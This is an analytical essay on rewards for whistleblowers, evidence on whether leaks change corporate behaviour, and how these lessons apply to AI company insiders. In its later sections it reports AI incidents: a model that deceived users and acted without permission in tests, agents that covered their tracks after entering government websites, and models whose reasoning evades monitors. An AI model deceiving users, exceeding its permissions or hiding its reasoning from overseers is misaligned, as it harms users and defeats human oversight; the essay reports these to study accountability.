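Butler and colleagues put volunteers into imaginary companies of three people, with six others playing the public. A manager could break the law to benefit the company at the public's expense. An employee, who shared in the gain, could report the manager at some cost to herself. If she did, the manager automatically paid a penalty. Some versions offered her a reward that more than covered this cost, and some let members of the public send her a smiling or frowning face.

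In an earlier version of their paper, Butler and colleagues wrote that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the other motives. The prospect of public judgment encouraged reports when the public could see the harm and discouraged them when it couldn't. This suggests that anonymity matters most for AI insiders who report hidden dangers, because they can't count on the public to understand why they did it.

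*Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared rewards with fines for not reporting and with a simple command to report. All three increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. The effect of the command is relevant to dangers that break no law, because a legislature could require staff to report a substantial danger even when there is no penalty from which to pay a reward. Fines would be harder to use, because a regulator can't fine someone for hiding a failure it doesn't know about, and an insider who had already waited too long might stay silent to avoid punishment.

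In the same experiment, people harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who had profited from it. Most employees of an AI company gain when its value rises, so many are closer to the second group, and their equity may make them less likely to report.

Other evidence suggests that rewards can discourage reporting. The law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel presented imaginary cases of misconduct to more than 2,000 employees and varied the legal incentives to report it (*The Incentives Matrix*, 2010). In some cases, people said they would be less likely to report with a reward than without one. This was most likely when the reward was small and the misconduct was serious enough for people to feel a duty to report it.

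A field experiment at Afghanistan's education ministry found the same problem with real reports. Staff could report absent colleagues in confidence. When they knew that nothing would happen to their colleagues, the ministry's offer of payment raised the share who reported from 6% to 12%. When they believed the absentees might be punished, the offer lowered it from 15% to 10%, apparently because people disliked being paid to hurt someone they worked with.

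Differences in setting help explain why these results diverge. In Butler's experiment, the employee reported a stranger playing a manager, while the Afghan staff reported real colleagues over a fairly minor offence. An engineer who reports that executives hid a dangerous test result falls between these cases. The executives have power over her, but a large penalty would also reduce the value of her colleagues' shares. If a government pays awards for reports about AI, it should avoid token sums, which could weaken an insider's sense of duty without covering her losses.

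A reward programme could let an insider give the money away. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that a payment to a good cause made people more likely to report misconduct inside their organisation than no payment did, and motivated them no less than cash. This option might suit an insider who wants to show that she did not speak for profit, though a donation would not support her financially.

*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) studied 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors influenced imagined and real decisions about reporting, but employees underestimated how strongly retaliation would affect them. Studies that rely on hypothetical answers, like Feldman and Lobel's, may therefore make protection from retaliation look less important than it is.

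### Late reports and internal channels

People might wait to report until the damage is larger if their award depends on the size of the penalty. Scheetz and Wall asked office workers and managers about a fraud that was either above or below the threshold for an SEC award. Participants who knew about the award seemed more inclined to delay their report. In interviews, some were confused about whether the $1 million threshold applied to the fraud or to the sanctions. Someone who doesn't realize that it applies to the sanctions may wait for the fraud to reach $1 million, so clearer rules might prevent some of the delay.

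Real whistleblowers don't seem to wait very long for fraud cases. At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But few of them could expect an award, and a year is a long time in AI, where a company may release several new models in that period.

Companies have long complained that awards draw reports away from managers who could fix the problem. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the award at 10% of the money recovered for whistleblowers who sue without first using their employer's reporting system. The institute is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include companies that face such suits.

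The evidence mostly contradicts this complaint. When the three court rulings made suing more profitable, Dey and colleagues found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. Kesselheim and his co-authors interviewed 22 company insiders, 18 of whom had first tried to get the problem fixed inside the company. However, neither study could count employees who reported internally and never sued. If larger awards led some employees like these to stay silent until they could sue, the figures might not show it.

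Companies have good reason to want internal reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports to the internal hotlines of US listed companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more went on to face about 7% fewer lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements. A manager who sees few complaints therefore shouldn't assume that nothing is wrong, because staff may not trust the hotline. The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevented the lawsuits, because a well-run company may have both a trusted hotline and less misconduct.

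The whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study describe much worse responses. They said most companies ignored the problem, 10% tried to cover it up and only 6% opened an investigation. Companies that responded well are largely missing from that sample, since their employees had less reason to sue. The SEC's award program encourages internal reports without making anyone rely on them, by dating a tip from the whistleblower's earlier report to the employer. An award for AI insiders could do the same.

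For fraud, the British regulators' position has become hard to defend. Awards seem to bring in somewhat more reports, and those reports are no worse than the others. Little evidence supports the regulators' fear that money would undermine internal reporting channels.

### From fraud to AI safety

Ordinary auditors can usually find out whether a hospital billed for treatment that a patient never had by comparing its bills with its patient records. Some AI failures can be checked in a similar way. If a company told customers that it had run a test and its logs show that it hadn't, an investigator with access to the logs can establish that the claim was false.

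Other reports depend on a forecast. An engineer might report that a new training method will make a model's reasoning unreadable within a year and that the company's monitors will then miss dangerous behaviour. Her managers may honestly disagree, and outside experts may be divided. Such a report can be sincere and well informed but still wrong. A court can't easily reward it as true or dismiss it as frivolous, so the measures of quality in the fraud studies don't apply.

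Suppose an AI whistleblower office has enough specialists to examine 50 reports a year. Without awards, it receives 60 reports, of which 30 are true. Awards raise the total to 300, of which 60 are true.

| | No awards | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 60 | 300 |
| True reports among them | 30 | 60 |
| True reports found if staff can spot the good ones at a glance | 30 | 50 |
| True reports found if staff must choose at random | 25 | 10 |

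If staff can quickly see which reports have good evidence, awards help the office find 20 more real failures. If they can't tell until they finish investigating, awards reduce the number of failures it finds from 25 to 10, even though twice as many true reports arrive. The fraud studies don't suggest that awards would dilute reports this badly. But they describe a system in which whistleblowers usually need a lawyer, and lawyers reject many weak cases because they have to put time into the ones they take. An AI office without that filter would need another, such as a requirement to submit dated test results or messages.

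Speed is another difference. Most *qui tam* cases stay sealed for about two years while the Justice Department investigates, and the whistleblower may not discuss the case in public. That delay is tolerable when the government is trying to recover money, because a company can repay it later with a penalty, but it would be dangerous if a model were already helping users make weapons. An AI office would need to decide what to do about the model urgently, without waiting for the slower decision about the award.

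Researchers would also struggle to measure deterrence. Leder-Luis could observe Medicare spending, and Berger and Lee could calculate the risk of fraud from published accounts. There is no comparable public record of how AI companies treat their most dangerous models in private. If disclosed incidents fell after an award programme began, outsiders wouldn't know whether companies had become safer or more secretive.

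The evidence for awards therefore applies most to false statements and skipped tests, which leave documents behind, and least to disputed judgments about conduct that is legal but dangerous.

### A study of AI employees

Researchers could begin by asking current and former AI staff what they would do in imagined cases. The cases would vary at random in the award (nothing, $200,000 or $2 million), the protection (strong or weak), the failure (a lie to investors or a danger that breaks no law) and the evidence (conclusive or disputed). Comparing the answers would show whether money or protection makes more difference, and for which kind of failure. Oelrich's findings imply that such a survey would underestimate the fear of retaliation, so the researchers should also ask about real concerns people have had, whether they reported them and what happened next.

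Counting real reports before and after a government introduced awards would avoid that problem but might not provide enough data. If 20,000 people work at the leading developers and one in a thousand makes a serious report each year, there would be 20 reports a year. A 6.9% increase, as in Dey and colleagues' study, would add one or two, while chance could easily move the total by four or five. Only a very large effect, such as a doubling, would be detectable within a few years.

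A better test of quality would use failures that researchers create. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing e-mails to see who reports them. Similarly, an AI company could, with employees' general consent, let an outside group plant fabricated safety failures in some teams' test logs and leave other logs unchanged. Some teams, chosen at random, could earn a reward for a correct report. The researchers would know which logs contained planted failures, so they could count missed failures and false alarms. Some planted failures should be ambiguous, because the evidence from fraud is weakest for ambiguous cases.

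Even this experiment would only measure reporting to people who want the reports. Reporting a failure that the company had agreed to plant would not endanger an employee's career, so researchers would still have to learn about retaliation from people who had reported real failures.

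## Do leaks change what companies do, and at what cost?

An accurate report can still change nothing, as the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring found. Defenders of leaks argue that publication forces companies to respond, because customers, investors and legislators learn of a problem that managers could otherwise ignore. Opponents expect companies to respond mainly by keeping more secrets from their own staff. Economists have tested some of these claims in cases of financial misconduct, where they can observe share prices, accounts and bank deposits.

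### Prices and accounts after an allegation

An event study compares a share's return in the days around a piece of news with the return it would normally have earned. Researchers usually estimate that normal return from how the share moved with the wider market beforehand. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of how much the news changed the share's value to investors.

*Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) covers 218 cases between 1989 and 2004 in which employees accused companies of financial misdeeds. In the five days around an allegation becoming public, the companies' shares fell an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and 7.3% when the employee alleged that managers had manipulated earnings.

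Some of the cases came from the press and others from complaints to OSHA, the US agency that handles many whistleblowers' claims of retaliation. Companies exposed in the press later improved several aspects of their governance, compared both with the year before and with similar companies. Those whose cases appeared only in OSHA's files, with little publicity, did not. This supports the case for publicity, but the groups may differ in other ways, because journalists tend to pick serious, well-documented allegations, and a company facing one might have had to reform anyway. The companies in the press group also faced more shareholder lawsuits than similar companies, and the lawsuits may have forced some of the changes.

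Private complaints to regulators seem to have some effect too. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than control companies for at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to *whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, an article by POGO, which campaigns for whistleblowers, his sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010.

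Wilde's result is compatible with Bowen and colleagues', because a company's accountants can become more careful without any change to its board. But employees may be most likely to complain when misreporting is at its worst, so it might have fallen even without their complaints. A comparison with control companies rules this out only if their accounts were equally bad to begin with.

Regulators also appear to achieve more with an insider's help. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) associated whistleblower involvement with larger fines, longer prison sentences for guilty executives and enforcement that began sooner. This may be because insiders come forward more often in the worst cases. Still, these whistleblowers reported to the government, so the findings count against the idea that only publicity works.

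Price falls this small make it hard to fund whistleblowing through trading. The insider in the earlier example owned $2 million of her employer's shares, faced an expected loss of $1.2 million and paid a 5% fee to borrow shares. A 2.8% fall would not cover the fee. With a 7.3% fall, she would have to short about $59 million of shares to break even.

### Leaked customer lists and tax evasion

Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician, copied customer files from LGT Bank in Liechtenstein and sold them to German intelligence. The public found out on 14 February 2008, when German police raided the home of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post, on suspicion of tax evasion. Investigators pursued about 800 more suspects in the following weeks, according to the Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022).

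Johannesen and Stolper (2021), in *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, asked whether the leak frightened people at other banks. They could not observe tax evasion directly, so they looked at the share prices of Swiss banks that later admitted helping Americans evade tax or came under US investigation for it. An earlier version of the study, in Stolper's thesis, covers 46 such banks. Their shares behaved normally in the ten days before the news, then lost 2.2% relative to the market in four days. Nobody had leaked these banks' own files, but Johannesen and Stolper think investors expected fewer customers and bankers to risk tax evasion now that a leak could expose them.

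Three further results support this explanation:

- Swiss banks without known links to tax evasion had no abnormal losses.
- Banks that US prosecutors later investigated lost 6.1%, while those that came forward voluntarily lost 1.2%.
- Foreign deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10% in the first quarter of 2008, compared with deposits elsewhere.

However, UBS, one of the banks under investigation, reported a huge quarterly loss from the financial crisis on the same day. One bank has little effect on an average of 46, but UBS could account for a good part of the 6.1%. The fall in deposits is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Swiss share prices, although some customers may have moved their money into other hidden assets instead of paying tax.

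Later leaks had less effect. Stolper's thesis lists 13 occasions when a newly leaked customer list, or a wider release of an old one, made the front page of a leading Swiss newspaper. After the first, most price reactions were too small to distinguish from chance. People had apparently learned in 2008 that a bank employee could expose them, and they learned little more from the next leak. If the same is true of AI, the first documented exposure of a hidden failure could change behaviour across the industry, while the tenth might affect only the company involved.

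In April 2016 journalists began publishing stories based on the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2018) linked the documents to 338 listed companies and estimated that the leak cost their shareholders $174 billion.

The companies were large, so this loss was a small share of their value. In a 2017 draft with a slightly longer list of companies, O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 0.7%, relative to companies in the same country and industry. Companies exposed to corrupt countries lost more. Badly governed companies lost less, perhaps because the leak made it harder for managers to steal from shareholders. The exposed companies' sales in corrupt regions then fell by 5–6% compared with those of other companies, which suggests that some had stopped paying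 bribes to win business.

Governments also responded. The Reuters Institute's *Gauging the Global Impacts of the ‘Panama Papers’ Three Years Later* reports official inquiries or debates in 45% of the countries it tracked, and a concrete reform, such as a new law, in nearly a fifth. The results came from reporters who had worked on the story and so had a reason to include every reform they could connect to it.

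Tax evasion and bribery were already crimes, and prosecutors could use the leaked files to bring cases. A leak about a dangerous but legal AI model would not carry the threat of prosecution.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen's disclosures are a closer parallel to AI cases because most of the conduct she revealed was legal. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in May 2021. She gave documents to the SEC, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them that September. On one slide, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

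No law clearly prohibited Facebook from running an app that made teenagers unhappy, so Haugen's lawyers argued in at least eight complaints to the SEC that the company had misled investors about what its research showed. This argument would allow a fraud case over harmful but legal conduct if the company had misled investors about it, but the SEC has apparently never brought one.

On 4 October 2021, the day after Haugen revealed her identity on television, Facebook's shares fell 4.9% and the Nasdaq index fell 2.1%. A crude event study would subtract the market's fall and put Facebook's abnormal loss at 2.8 percentage points. But Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp also stopped working for about six hours that day, so nobody can tell how much of the loss was due to Haugen.

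Two weeks after the first articles, the company paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. It still defended the idea but said it wanted more time to consult parents and regulators. The leak probably hastened the pause, but the company was already under pressure from 44 attorneys general, who had asked it in May to drop the plan.

Haugen's leak had a similar effect on the law. She testified to Congress and to the British and European parliaments, but the EU had already proposed its Digital Services Act in 2020, and Britain had been planning an online safety law since 2019. In the US, state attorneys general began investigating Instagram two months after the first articles, and 42 of them sued Meta in 2023. Congress still hasn't passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which senators introduced in 2022.

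Facebook restricted internal discussion after Haugen left. In October 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the company was making internal groups on safety and elections private and removing members whose jobs did not involve that work. Facebook gave leaks as the reason when it announced the change. Critics of leaks often claim that it also restricted internal research.

The evidence about research is more disputed. *The Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that current and former employees had given Congress documents on a change the company made to its research rules about six weeks after the disclosures. According to the documents, the company advised researchers studying sensitive subjects, such as children and harassment, to involve lawyers so that their messages would be legally privileged, and to avoid words such as "illegal". The company denied suppressing research and said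 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can approve many studies while making their findings vaguer and harder for other staff to see.

### What OpenAI changed after public disclosures

AI companies rarely say that a leak made them change a policy. The table compares OpenAI's conduct before and after five disclosures.

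| Disclosure | What OpenAI did | Was the disclosure the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Vox publishes the exit agreements, May 2024 | Released former staff from the non-disparagement clause within about a week | Largely. Altman apologised in response to the article, but said the company had already been rewriting its exit papers for about a month. |
| AI insiders publish the "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Published its whistleblowing policy in October | Possibly. Reports of the SEC complaint and questions from senators had come in between. |
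| The Information describes GPT-6 Astra's less readable reasoning, 1 September 2026 | Began releasing the model two days later and looked for the leaker | It caused the investigation, but no known change to the model. |
| *The New York Times* reports the ignored e-mails, 29 September 2026 | Introduced faster monitoring and stricter rules for engineers | No. The changes came first. |
| Three dismissed researchers publish a letter, 8 October 2026 | Agreed that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment, and named outside assessors in November | Partly. OpenAI answered the letter, but had promised to bring in assessors in September. |

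The order of events matters especially for the e-mails. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, published the day before the *Times* article, already describes software meant to flag misbehaving agents within 15 minutes and attributes it to the earlier incidents. Someone who compared only OpenAI's July and October policies might have credited the leak with the change.

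The response to the researchers' letter also contained less new policy than it seemed to. In the statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders said monitoring had long been a core part of their research and that they were already finalising contracts with assessors.

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model deceived users more often than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This was one of the company's most expensive safety decisions, and its safety chief explained it on the record. The case is good evidence that authorised channels can stop a release.

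But OpenAI's executives knew that outsiders were watching. Asianet Newsable reports that a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra may have found it easier to persuade executives because the Hugging Face attack was already public.

Public exposure may also have made OpenAI more open about later breaches. OpenAI published its framework for disclosing incidents less than two weeks after the press exposed the hijacking of the German-language wiki. By early October it said it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). It said a notification did not always mean that its agents had reached confidential information. OpenAI might have made these disclosures anyway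 as it worked through its logs. Any effect of the exposure would be due to outside investigators, not a leaker.

Nobody can isolate the effect of one disclosure in the autumn of 2026, because so much happened at once. Between 28 September and 1 October, OpenAI cancelled a model, the *Times* published the e-mails, six companies signed the White House accord and OpenAI confirmed the three dismissals. On 1 October the security firm Asymmetric Security also reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

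### Share prices after the AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI is private, and so was Anthropic when it disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, so neither had a public share price to study. On GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation, Asianet Newsable reports only a "bearish" mood among small investors on the website Stocktwits, not a change in price.

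Mills's November article on models that hide their reasoning is the obvious case for testing whether investors react, since Anthropic had listed its shares by then. But the shares had traded for only three full days, too few to estimate how they normally moved. Option prices implied daily volatility of 6%, so a researcher could confidently distinguish the article's effect from chance only if it caused a one-day fall of about 12% or more. The shares' slip below the offering price that morning is therefore not evidence that investors cared about the article.

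Companies with many other businesses are no easier to study. The effect of an OpenAI failure on Microsoft's share price, or of Google's own incident on Alphabet's, might be too small to detect.

Investors react to AI mistakes that threaten sales. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after its chatbot Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. The error was harmless, but investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft. They might worry less about a model that could help make a biological weapon if they didn't expect that danger to hurt sales.

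### The costs of leaks

The best-documented cost is that companies let fewer staff see sensitive work. Facebook blamed leaks when it closed its safety groups to some employees, some of whom might have spotted the next problem. Leaks are less clearly the cause of tighter access at AI companies. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss new models, mainly because it feared foreign spies and copying by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A company worried about theft would impose many of the same restrictions even if its employees never spoke to journalists.

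Lost candour is difficult to measure, because researchers would need to know what people would have said in private. The US central bank provides a rare test. Most members of its interest-rate committee didn't know until 1993 that the bank kept transcripts of their meetings. That year, the bank agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

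*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found benefits as well. The researchers used software to analyse the transcripts and compared new members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After 1993 the new members conformed more but also came better prepared, and the researchers think the effect on preparation was probably stronger. An AI safety team might argue less and check its claims more carefully if it expected outsiders to read its messages. But the central bankers knew when and how the bank would publish their words, whereas a safety team wouldn't know which messages a leaker would choose to release.

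The security harm from a leak depends on what gets out, and publishing working hacking tools can do serious damage. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the US National Security Agency, though nobody knows whether an insider was responsible. A month later, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix before the tools became public, but many organisations had not installed it.

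Nobody has traced comparable harm to a warning from an AI insider. Most of these warnings have described contracts, neglected safeguards or test results in general terms and included nothing an attacker could run. The article about GPT-6 Astra's reasoning may have helped rivals, but nobody has shown that it led any of them to copy the design.

Leaks can also harm bystanders. The tax-haven leaks exposed some customers who had done nothing wrong, since holding a foreign bank account is not a crime. Logs from an AI company could contain users' private conversations, which a leaker would have to remove.

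### The disclosures with the best record

The LGT leak has the strongest evidence of an effect. It began when Kieber gave tax authorities documents they could use to prosecute people, and publicity then frightened others who were breaking the same laws. For AI, the closest equivalent would be dated proof of a false safety claim or a skipped test, given to a regulator that can impose a penalty and later made public.

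When a company has broken no law, publicity has worked best against a specific practice that the company can easily end. OpenAI could cancel a contract clause within days, and Facebook could pause an app it had not launched. A company would lose much more by giving up a less readable model that is more powerful than its rivals, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the leak.

Documents make a large difference in both situations. Facebook could dispute what its slide meant but not that its researchers had written it, while readers of Mills's article had to trust anonymous sources. The record is biased towards successful leaks, because studies rarely include leaks that an editor rejected or that everyone ignored.
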